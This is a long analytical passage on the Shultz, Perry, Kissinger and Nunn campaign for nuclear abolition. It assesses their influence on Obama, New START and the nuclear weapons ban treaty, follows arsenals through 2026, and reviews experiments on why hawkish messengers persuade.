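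The group held a second conference on 24 and 25 October 2007, with working sessions on force cuts, launch readiness and control of nuclear fuel. The Hoover Institution's *Reykjavik Revisited* (2007) is the conference programme. The four published a second article, "Toward a Nuclear-Free World", on 15 January 2008. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*, by Shultz, Perry and colleagues, reprints both articles.

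The second article was more specific and concentrated on what the United States and Russia could do, since they held close to 95 per cent of the world's warheads. The four asked them to extend the inspection rules of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which would expire on 5 December 2009. They also wanted both countries to discard any remaining Cold War plans for massive attacks and to cooperate on missile defence and early warning. An incident in August 2007 had shown the risk of accidents, when an American bomber flew across the country carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nobody noticed for 36 hours that the warheads were missing. The four now compared abolition to the top of a mountain that nobody could see yet.

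"Toward a Nuclear-Free World", the January 2008 op-ed, also listed 14 former secretaries of state, secretaries of defense and national security advisers who had shown "general support for this project", including James Baker, Colin Powell, Madeleine Albright, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Robert McNamara. Shultz, Kissinger and Perry had held such posts themselves, so 17 of the 24 living former holders who had left government, or about 70 per cent, supported the project. Shultz put the share at about three-quarters in 2011, while he, Perry and colleagues wrote "more than half" in a later edition of *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. A person could give general support while thinking abolition a distant hope. Even so, no earlier appeal had gathered so many people who had helped to run American security policy.

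Former officials in other countries wrote similar articles, usually in groups of about four from different parties. By October 2010 groups in 13 countries had done so. Some signatories had worked on earlier campaigns. David Owen, who signed the British article, had sat on the Palme Commission, and the French signatory Michel Rocard had sat on the Canberra Commission. Three of the countries, Britain, France and Russia, had nuclear weapons, and none of the groups came from China, India, Pakistan or Israel. Only the British, Italian, German and Polish articles appeared before Obama adopted the goal in Prague, the Polish one by just two days. The other nine came afterwards, so the foreign support was partly a response to Obama and can't have done much to persuade him.

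### From candidates' speeches to government policy

Gorbachev, also a retired statesman, endorsed the appeal in *The Wall Street Journal* on 31 January 2007. The first sign of support from a serving government came on 25 June, when the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, cited the article in a speech in Washington. She said the world needed both a vision of a world free of nuclear weapons and progressive steps to cut warheads, and that both were "at the moment too weak". She adopted the four's formula without giving up anything, and her government had won a parliamentary vote in March to replace the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Beckett lost her post the week of the speech, when Gordon Brown became prime minister.

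On 2 October 2007, Obama, then a senator running for president, said at DePaul University in Chicago that "America seeks a world in which there are no nuclear weapons." His aides explained that getting there would take longer than one presidency. A news report that Guinnessy reproduces in *Obama to urge elimination of nuclear weapons* said he was endorsing the op-ed's call. The Republican National Committee accused him of "playing to the fringe elements of his party". Right after this charge, the Taipei Times (2007) noted that Kissinger and Shultz, both former Republican secretaries of state, supported the idea.

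John McCain, who was about to become the Republican nominee, took up the same goal in May 2008, though his party had called the idea fringe eight months earlier. He quoted Reagan's wish to see nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth" and added, "That is my dream, too."

The goal became policy soon after Obama took office. On 1 April 2009, he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, committed their countries to it at a meeting in London. An Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2009) called this unprecedented. On 5 April Obama spoke in Prague of "America's commitment to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons", though he warned that it might not happen in his lifetime. He promised a new arms treaty with Russia, ratification of the test ban, a treaty to end production of material for bombs, an international fuel bank and an effort to secure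 vulnerable nuclear material within four years. These promises correspond to five of the eight steps. He did not mention the steps on warning times and short-range weapons, which would have changed how American forces operated.

The four met Obama in the Oval Office on 19 May, six weeks after the speech. He told reporters that the four had "helped inspire policies of this administration" that he had set out in Prague, and added that nobody would accuse them of being dreamers (Obama 2009, *Remarks Following a Meeting on the United States Nonproliferation Policy*).

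On 24 September the four attended a Security Council summit that Obama chaired. The council unanimously passed Resolution 1887, which committed its members to creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons. The resolution contained many of the measures on the four's list but no deadline for disarmament. In July, at their summit in Italy, the Group of Eight leading economies had adopted nearly the same phrase about creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons. The four's project had held talks with Italian officials, and one of its staff, Isabelle Williams, said "we like to think" that the phrase came from those talks. The leaders could also have been following the Prague speech.

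The Defense Department's nuclear posture review of April 2010 applied the goal to American forces. It made preventing nuclear terrorism and proliferation the top priority of nuclear policy. The administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and decided to retire the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. But it kept its long-range missiles ready for rapid launch. Changing that kind of posture was the first step the four had proposed. It also left American nuclear bombs in Europe until NATO could reach a common position on them.

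This was a commitment by serving governments, which is level 2 on the scale set out earlier. The administration left cuts in deployed long-range weapons to the New START treaty with Russia, which the Senate approved in December 2010.

### Did the four change the outcome?

The public commitments all came after January 2007, so the article could have influenced them, and Beckett and several reporters linked some of them to it. Obama's interest in the subject was much older, so the article could not have started it. Carnegie Corporation writes that his senior thesis at Columbia University was about Soviet nuclear disarmament. Soon after his election to the Senate in 2004, before he had a permanent office, he called Nunn, and they talked for more than an hour about nuclear weapons and other issues. Nunn advised him to work with Lugar, which he did.

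Obama made the phone call, so he was interested in the subject before any of the four tried to interest him. But the call also shows a former senator guiding a new one towards the subject two years before the op-ed. The public campaign has overshadowed this private contact.

Other channels are well documented. Nunn and Perry were on the panel of senior national security advisers that Obama's campaign announced in June 2008. Several people who had endorsed the second article after the 2007 conference later joined his administration. Ashton Carter became an under secretary of defense, Rose Gottemoeller led the negotiations on the new treaty with Russia, and Brooke Anderson, who had worked at NTI, became chief of staff of the National Security Council. The arguments therefore reached the White House, but these appointments don't show that anyone changed their mind. A president who already wanted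 arms reductions would have hired arms control specialists anyway, and most of these appointees had worked on the subject for years before 2007.

There is good reason to think that Obama would have declared the same goal without the articles. Brookings' *A Nuclear Free World* noted in October 2007 that two of his rivals for the Democratic nomination, John Edwards and Bill Richardson, had made similar pledges. The United States had been formally committed to disarmament since 1968, though Brookings observes that few administrations had built their nuclear policy around it. Robert Gates, the defense secretary under George W. Bush and then under Obama, said in October 2008 that three presidents he had worked for, Carter, Reagan and the elder Bush, had "genuinely wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons". In the text the Acronym Institute published, he says the four had more recently "echoed that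 sentiment".

Some governments had also kept the proposals alive. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden formed the New Agenda Coalition in 1998 to press the nuclear powers to disarm. In 2000, partly under its pressure, all the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, agreed on thirteen practical steps. These included a test ban, an end to the production of bomb material and further cuts in arsenals, so the parties had already agreed to most of what the four, and Obama, proposed. Britain and Norway had been working with five other countries on disarmament since 2005, which helps to explain Beckett's speech. Norway hosted a conference on the four's agenda in February 2008. Its foreign minister was Jonas Gahr Støre, who later, as prime minister, helped start the 2026 call on AI.

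The Bush administration stayed in office for two years after the first article and did not adopt the goal of abolition, even though two of the authors were famous Republicans. The articles were therefore not enough without a president who was already sympathetic, and such a president might at least have given a speech endorsing the goal even if they had never been published.

The stronger case for the four's influence is that they made it politically easier for Obama to adopt the goal of abolition. As a young Democrat with little experience in national security, he would have been an easy target if he had called for it alone, and the Republican committee's attack in 2007 shows the kind of criticism he could expect. Deana Arsenian, a Carnegie official, thought that without the four Obama might have found himself far ahead of public opinion. Nunn himself said only that their greatest contribution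 was perhaps "freeing up the political space" for Obama.

People who ran or paid for the campaign had an interest in believing that the four gave Obama "political cover", but others agree, including Fay, who uses that phrase and thinks the whole enterprise misguided. Obama's remark about dreamers only makes sense if he expected someone to accuse him of being one. In November 2009 the Hewlett Foundation's *For The Toward A World Free Of Nuclear Weapons Project* (2009), the record of its grant to Hoover, justified the money by saying that Shultz, Drell and Goodby would provide the "credibility and nonpartisan stamp" that the administration still needed to get treaties ratified. The foundation was explaining a grant rather than trying to credit the four for past work.

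McCain's support for abolition is stronger evidence than Obama's that the op-eds had an influence beyond coinciding with a change of party. Unlike Obama, he had no student thesis on disarmament, and nothing in a Republican primary rewarded him for taking up the cause. He cited Reagan rather than Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn, but they had built their article around Reagan's vision at Reykjavik, and Kissinger was supporting McCain's campaign.

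George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn made nuclear abolition respectable enough for both 2008 presidential nominees to support. This made it easier for Obama to announce the goal ten weeks into his presidency and take it to the Security Council that autumn. The four probably did not give him the goal, and they did not write most of its programme. Approval from prominent hawks makes it politically easier to state such a goal, but ratifying a treaty or taking missiles off alert needs votes in the Senate or the cooperation of the armed forces, which the four could not provide.

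## What became of nuclear abolition, 2010–2026

Barack Obama could announce the goal of abolition on his own, but he needed two-thirds of the senators voting to approve New START, the arms treaty that he and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The cut was small, because a 2002 treaty already required both countries to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012, and New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Its inspections and data exchanges probably mattered more than its limits, because the old inspection rules had lapsed in December 2009.

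### The price of Senate approval

Republican senators wanted money for the laboratories and factories that make American warheads. Their chief negotiator, Jon Kyl of Arizona, obtained a promise of about $85 billion over ten years, including some $4 billion that the administration added in November 2010. The administration also planned to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. On 22 December the Senate approved the New START treaty by 71 votes to 26. Every Democrat voted for it, as did thirteen Republicans, six more than it needed, but Kyl voted against it.

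Eleven months earlier, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn had asked for more money for the weapons laboratories. In "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 20 January 2010, they wrote that deep budget cuts over five years had harmed the three laboratories. They relied on the report of a congressional commission that Perry had led with James Schlesinger, another former defense secretary, and on a study by JASON, an independent panel of scientists who advise the government. The JASON study found that engineers could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades, but that the necessary expertise was under threat. The four added that verifying disarmament would take the same skills, and that defending the country would "always take precedence over all other priorities".

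Nine days later Vice President Joe Biden announced in the same newspaper that the next budget would give the weapons complex an extra $600 million. Officials settle a budget months before they publish it, so the earlier article can't have caused the increase. Perry's commission, which Biden cited, had reported in 2009 and is more likely to have influenced the budget.

In December, Kissinger and Shultz helped the treaty more directly. With three other Republican former secretaries of state, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell, they urged the Senate in *The Washington Post* to ratify it. They were addressing a few senators of their own party about a vote only weeks away, and former officials rarely have a better chance to influence a decision. Even so, their effect is hard to separate from that of the money. When Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, a state with a large weapons plant,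 announced that he would vote for the treaty, he cited the $85 billion plan.

The modernisation programme has since grown far beyond the promises of 2010. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and replacing American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, describes a new land-based missile, submarine and bomber, with work on the warheads for each. The missile is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than planned. Most of this would probably have happened without New START, since the existing missiles date from the 1970s and the submarines from the 1980s. The bargain mainly made it harder for a Democratic president to delay the work.

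### The stall

New START took effect in February 2011. The next month, the four published "Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Proliferation", their fullest explanation of why they distrusted nuclear deterrence. They argued that deterrence depends on "calculations for which there is no historical experience". American planners had looked for ways to use nuclear weapons short of all-out war, but had never solved the problem of escalation. The weapons had therefore helped to prevent only the most extreme threats, and had not stopped Moscow from invading Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, prevented the wars in Korea and Vietnam, or saved the Soviet Union from collapse.

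The four supported New START's limits and wanted deeper cuts, including in short-range weapons. They also acknowledged more openly than in 2007 that Washington and Moscow could cut only so far if other countries were building up, and that some states would keep their weapons until somebody dealt with a hostile neighbour or a weak conventional army. In 2007 they had presented abolition as the goal that would make practical steps possible, but by 2011 they were giving more weight to political conditions that would have to come first. In another joint article in March 2013, they complained that the work was not keeping pace with the threat.

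Negotiations on further cuts produced no agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Obama's Prague Vision on Hold* (2014) reports that the administration would have gone well below 1,550 warheads if Russia had been willing. NATO's European members might even have accepted the withdrawal of American nuclear bombs from Europe in return for deep cuts in Russia's short-range weapons. In Berlin in June 2013 Obama offered to reduce deployed long-range warheads by up to a third. Moscow wanted limits on American missile defences, which Republican senators refused even to discuss. On the fifth anniversary of the Prague speech, George Perkovich, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Nuclear Zero After Crimea* (2014) that the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons had "nearly evaporated from international politics". Russia had annexed Crimea a few weeks earlier, but the talks had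 already stalled before that.

Obama never got a Senate vote on the test ban treaty. In 2016 he considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first, but dropped the idea after several cabinet members objected, including his defense secretary, Ashton Carter. Carter had endorsed the four's second article in 2008. The four had not asked for such a promise, so he wasn't breaking with them. But he had more power over nuclear forces than any other endorser who joined the administration, and he used it to defend existing policy.

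Shultz died in February 2021, aged 100. That year Perry, Kissinger and Nunn published a tribute, *Building on George Shultz’s Vision of a World Without Nuclear Weapons*, which credited him with leading their work for fifteen years and repeated their 2007 case for pairing the goal of abolition with practical steps. The United States and Russia had just extended New START but had not agreed on new cuts to their arsenals since 2010.

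### Warheads before and after 2007

The world had about 26,000 nuclear warheads at the start of 2007, by SIPRI's estimate at the time, and 12,187 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. These totals include retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. In January 2026, military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads available for use. Of these, 4,012 were on missiles or at air bases, ready for use.

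The matching figure for 2007 is uncertain, because Russia does not publish the size of its stockpile and outsiders could not tell how many of its roughly 15,000 warheads were awaiting dismantlement. The minimum is about 14,000. The American stockpile held 7,853 warheads in September 2006, according to figures the government later declassified, and SIPRI counted about 5,600 operational Russian warheads at the start of 2007 and fewer than 1,000 in the other nuclear states. Usable warheads have therefore fallen by at least 30 per cent since 2007, while the total has fallen by 53 per cent.

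Most of the decline in nuclear warheads came before Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn began their campaign in 2007. The world total, about 70,000 in 1986, fell by some 44,000 in the 21 years to 2007, or about 2,100 a year, and by about 14,000 in the next 19 years, or about 730 a year. The American stockpile fell by 5,304 between September 2000 and September 2008, roughly George W. Bush's presidency, and by 1,255 over the following eight years, roughly Obama's. In the year to September 2007 alone, the Bush administration removed 2,144 warheads, more than the United States removed over the next sixteen years. Bush had ordered those cuts in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair to Obama, who had fewer surplus weapons to remove, but the figures rule out crediting the campaign with the trend. The four acknowledged in 2008 that cuts in deployed long-range warheads were already in progress.

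The decline may now be ending. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, though part of the increase reflects a new estimate of Russian forces. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that it will start rising in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. Former ministers in both countries had published articles modelled on those by the four.

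### The end of New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed a single five-year extension, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said that day that it had been "badly negotiated" and that experts should work on a better one (DW, 2026).

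Since New START expired, no treaty has limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that his country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's short-range weapons, which New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because the United States and Russia should cut first. Half a year after the treaty expired, Washington and Moscow were still not talking about the subject, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

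Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In its two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

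The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis thinks the Shenzhen declaration adds only the promised dialogue to the *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (White House, 2022), which the same three countries issued with Britain and France. In 2022 the five governments still called a world without nuclear weapons their "ultimate goal", but the Shenzhen declaration does not mention it. In *The 700 Club* (2026), Lewis suggests that each of the three powers pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which was New START's limit. All three are already below it, and satellites can count launchers, so the pledge would require neither cuts nor inspectors. It would not limit warheads, and Lewis offers it only as a way to buy time.

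### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

While the nuclear powers failed to agree on cuts, other governments banned the weapons without them. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, farming and medical services. Participants included the Red Cross movement and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of citizens' groups founded by doctors in Melbourne in 2007.

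The conference organisers had learned from the campaign against land mines. They shifted the discussion from deterrence, on which the nuclear powers had most of the expertise, to humanitarian harm, on which doctors and relief agencies knew more. Any country could claim an interest, because fallout crosses borders. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. The United States and Britain stayed away from the first two conferences, which the European Leadership Network thought a mistake. Austria then gathered support for a pledge to close what it saw as a gap in the law, since treaties banned chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones.

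Supporters of abolition finally took the project to the United Nations General Assembly, where states decide by vote and none has a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, stationing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

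Non-nuclear states had been working towards a ban like this for decades. In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, Egel (2025) reviews political scientist Kjølv Egeland's history of the subject and singles out a 1996 model treaty, which made no progress at the time but gave later campaigners a text to build on. Egeland argues that non-nuclear states wanted recognition as equals as well as disarmament. Mexico has been a leader in these efforts throughout. Sweden was prominent for much of the Cold War, but it never joined the ban and entered NATO in 2024.

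The four had little to do with the ban. Their plan depended on persuading the governments that owned nuclear weapons to move first. Supporters of the ban wanted to make the weapons illegitimate first and hoped that this would later put pressure on the owners. The United States, Britain and France boycotted the negotiations and said they would never join.

The four's campaign had some indirect connections to the ban. Norway hosted a conference on the four's agenda in 2008 and the first humanitarian conference in 2013. Former prime minister Malcolm Fraser signed the Australian version of the 2007 article with Tilman Ruff, one of ICAN's founders. In 2010, in the hopeful mood after Obama's Prague speech, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, in a passage that supporters of the ban often quoted. Disappointment with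 the nuclear powers after 2010 probably did more for the ban than the optimism of 2009.

Retired officials were late to support the ban. In September 2020, 56 former presidents, prime ministers and ministers from 20 NATO countries, Japan and South Korea published a letter urging their governments to join it. The signatories included two former secretaries-general of NATO and Jean Chrétien, a former prime minister of Canada who had also signed the Canadian version of the four's article. None of the 22 governments joined.

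The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states belong to it. That is over a third of the UN's membership, the usual minimum for a norm to reach its tipping point in Finnemore and Sikkink's account. But no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined, so the treaty lacks what they call critical states. It is a level 2 result and has not led to the removal of any warheads.

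### Competing explanations

Analysts disagree about whether the four chose the wrong strategy, served the wrong interests or asked for the right things at a bad time. *Re-thinking the Political Strategy for Nuclear Disarmament* (2014), a policy brief from the Singapore research institute RSIS, faults the campaign for relying on the United States and Russia to keep making cuts through arms control, in the hope that this would somehow turn into disarmament for everyone. The brief recommends asking every nuclear state outright whether it would take part, at the risk of a decisive no.

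The twelve years since support the diagnosis, because the two largest powers made no further agreement and the other arsenals grew. The proposed alternative doesn't look better, since China refused to join arms control talks in 2020 and again in 2026. The brief also describes the 2008 article better than the 2007 one, whose first item was work with the leaders of all the nuclear powers. A different diplomatic format would not have removed the quarrel over missile defence, the opposition in the Senate or the war in Ukraine.

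The anti-nuclear activists Darwin BondGraham, Will Parrish and Nicholas Robinson object to the campaign itself. In a 2009 article on ZNetwork, they note that Shultz had been president of the engineering company Bechtel for eight years. Bechtel and the University of California had won the contracts to run the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, and Perry and the physicist Sidney Drell sat on the boards of the companies that the partners formed to run them. They also quote letters to Senator Pete Domenici, a supporter of the laboratories. Kissinger wrote in favour of continuing research on a new warhead, while Shultz and Perry argued for better facilities to make warheads "of any design". The activists conclude that talk of abolition helped to keep public money going to the laboratories.

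The four had publicly asked for a larger budget for the weapons complex, and it rose from about $6.4 billion in 2010 to about $19 billion in 2024. The booklet that reprints their articles lists Shultz's and Perry's former offices and Stanford posts but does not mention Bechtel or the board seat.

But Congress cut off funding for the new warhead in December 2007, and Obama ended the programme in 2009. Most of the growth in the budget came after 2017, when nobody in power was promoting abolition. The laboratories also had more natural allies in senators like Kyl, who got them $85 billion without endorsing abolition. So the evidence for a hidden motive is thin. The activists have a stronger case against the plan itself. The four's version of abolition never required the laboratories to shrink in the near term, so the laboratories' supporters could endorse it without giving anything up.

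Another criticism, made by Egeland (2020) in *Who stole disarmament?*, is that campaigners wrongly remember the late 1980s and 1990s as a time of shared commitment to abolition. In his view, governments used those years to justify keeping nuclear weapons as a hedge against an uncertain future. He argues that belief in a lost consensus protects the existing order, because it makes the old methods look sound and new ones, such as the ban, look divisive. In a later commentary, *Nuclear Weapons and Adversarial Politics*, Egeland (2021) credits the ban with exposing a "feigned abolitionist consensus".

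Some of the record supports him. The Security Council, including all five of its nuclear-armed permanent members, endorsed the goal of abolition in 2009, but none of the five attended the negotiations for a treaty to make it law. The 2007 article, too, asked how to "rekindle the vision" of a summit that had ended without agreement. But the nuclear powers eliminated tens of thousands of warheads by the methods he criticises. Egel makes the related point that states seeking recognition can undervalue cuts that the nuclear powers negotiate among themselves.

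Perkovich defends the goal of abolition, though he thinks it is distant. He argues that nuclear weapons encourage governments to rely on a threat too drastic to carry out and to neglect diplomacy and conventional defence, and that governments would do better to plan as if the weapons did not exist. In 2014 he predicted that without much better relations among the United States, Russia and China, the United States and Russia would not go below about a thousand deployed warheads each and China would keep building more. He also expected weaker states to value nuclear weapons more if Russia gained from its intervention in Ukraine. The first prediction has held, and there are signs of the second, as public figures in Poland and South Korea now discuss a national bomb. This record makes him a good judge of the obstacles, but it is not evidence that announcing the goal achieved anything.

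The four's defenders can also say that the near-term steps were worth taking whatever happened to abolition. The four made this argument themselves in 2008, when they wrote that such steps could reduce nuclear dangers "in and of themselves". The eight steps in the 2007 article had these results by 2026:

| Step | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| More warning time | Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian |
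| Large cuts in all nuclear forces | New START lowered the limits on deployed warheads, but it has expired and stockpiles are growing |
| No short-range weapons | The United States is developing new ones, and Russia says it has placed some in Belarus |
| Test ban treaty | The Senate has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Secure weapons and materials | Substantial progress |
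| Control of uranium enrichment | An international fuel reserve exists, but Iran went on to enrich uranium close to weapons grade |
| No new material for bombs | No treaty exists, and North Korea is speeding up production |
| Resolve regional conflicts | India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, and North Korea has about 60 warheads |

Governments made progress on securing nuclear material. Nunn's organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012 and 22 in 2018. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in March 2012, two years before Russia first invaded. Obama's Prague promise and the four summits he started gave this work a deadline and the attention of heads of government. But the Bush administration had begun a programme to remove such material in 2004, so the work did not need the goal of abolition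 to begin.

The fuel reserve also predates the op-eds. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps this uranium in Kazakhstan to supply countries that lose access to reactor fuel, so that they have less reason to enrich their own. In September 2006, a month before the Hoover conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million towards the reserve, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments put in twice as much. They did, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

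## Experiments on which messengers persuade

George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn may have made nuclear abolition respectable largely because few people expected former hawks to support it. This explanation can't be properly tested from history, because nobody can observe how their 2007 article would have been received if four lifelong peace campaigners had signed it instead. Researchers can test the effect of the messenger by giving similar groups of people the same message from different messengers and comparing the results.

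### Why an unlikely messenger is informative

The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Political scientists call a leader who favours confronting adversaries a hawk and one who favours cooperating with them a dove. Goldfien (2025) sets out the standard explanation of Nixon's advantage in *To Agree or Not to Agree*. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do. When a dove proposes better relations with a rival, voters can't tell whether conditions favour it or whether the dove would have proposed it anyway. Hawks dislike cooperation, so when a hawk proposes it, voters infer that there must be a good reason.

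The same reasoning applies to warnings. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. The numbers in this example are made up.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20 per cent chance of being serious. Of 1,000 such dangers, 200 would be serious. A campaigner who warns about 95 per cent of the serious ones and 80 per cent of the others gives 190 correct warnings and 640 false alarms. Only 190 of the 830 warnings are correct, so hearing one raises the listener's belief from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

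A former hawk who dislikes calling for restraint warns about 30 per cent of the serious dangers and 3 per cent of the others. That makes 60 correct warnings and 24 false alarms, so a warning from him raises the listener's belief that a danger is serious to about 71 per cent. He misses most of the serious dangers, but his warnings are far more informative than the campaigner's because he so rarely raises a false alarm.

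Suppose a company pays the hawk to promote the danger, and he therefore warns about 20 per cent of the dangers that aren't serious. He still gives 60 correct warnings, but his false alarms rise from 24 to 160. The listener's belief that the danger is serious reaches only about 27 per cent, little more than after the campaigner's warning.

In general, the listener multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by the likelihood ratio. This is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is serious, divided by the chance of hearing it if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 4, and the ratio is about 1.2 for the campaigner, 10 for the hawk and 1.5 for the paid hawk. The rule also covers silence:

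| Messenger (made-up numbers) | Warns if serious | Warns if not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Former hawk | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |
| Former hawk with a paid interest | 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |

If a campaigner decides not to warn about a danger, that is good evidence that the danger is small, but a hawk's silence is weak evidence because hawks rarely give such warnings.

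More hawks help only if they make up their minds separately. A second former hawk who reached the same view independently would raise the listener's belief from 71 per cent to about 96 per cent, but one who signs whenever his friend does would add nothing. Kissinger, who said he signed the 2007 article out of respect for the others, was in between. Zachary Griffiths and Olivia Simon studied more than 1,340 endorsements of political candidates by retired American officers between 2004 and 2016. According to Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020), they concluded that officers seemed to endorse candidates because fellow officers asked them to, rather than because of party preference. A list of 500 generals may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

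The advantage of arguing against type also wears off with repetition. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, point out that the labels "hawk" and "dove" would lose their meaning if leaders regularly acted against type. New listeners will see a former hawk who has called for restraint every year for a decade as a campaigner.

Finally, the messenger has to know something the listener doesn't. If the former hawk can't tell a serious danger from a trivial one, he is equally likely to warn about both, so his warning is uninformative, however much it surprises people. His warning is also uninformative if the listener has already seen the evidence that changed his mind. Goldfien argues from this that hawks should have no special power to convince well-informed elites, and a minister with a good technical staff may be that well informed.

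### Hawks and doves making peace

People don't necessarily reason as Bayes' rule recommends. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether a hawk really has an advantage. In an experiment described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read in spring 2017 about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he kept the existing policy.

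Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of the president by 35 percentage points if he was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents were more confident that withdrawing served the national interest when the president was a hawk, as the theory predicts. They also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. This second effect has nothing to do with evidence, and it probably helps someone seeking votes more than someone who has retired.

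The hawk still lost approval by making the gesture. He gained approval only when respondents then read that China had responded in a friendly way, and even then respondents penalized a dove. If the result carries over to former officials, an unlikely messenger makes an unpopular proposal less politically damaging to support without making it popular. Nunn made a similar claim about the abolition campaign when he spoke of freeing up political space.

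Agreements on dangerous technologies usually need the support of foreign governments too, and a hawkish reputation may make that support harder to win. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) reports two experiments run in 2021 with 2,389 and 2,186 American adults. Respondents read about a Russian president, either a hawk or a dove, who closed some of his country's Arctic bases, and then decided whether the United States should close some of its own.

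When the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic and Russia closed one of seven bases, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk. The figure was 16 points higher if he was a dove. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. They saw the hawk's unexpected behaviour as a possible trick, whereas the Americans in the earlier experiment had taken such behaviour as a sign that peace made sense. Closing more bases did not clearly reduce the hawk's disadvantage. When Russia was the stronger power and closed only one base, few respondents wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference.

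A retired hawk can no longer order military concessions such as base closures, so a foreign government has less reason to fear a trick. It may still suspect that he is serving his country's interests while claiming to be independent. If so, an American hawk's appeal for restraint could work well in Washington but badly in Beijing.

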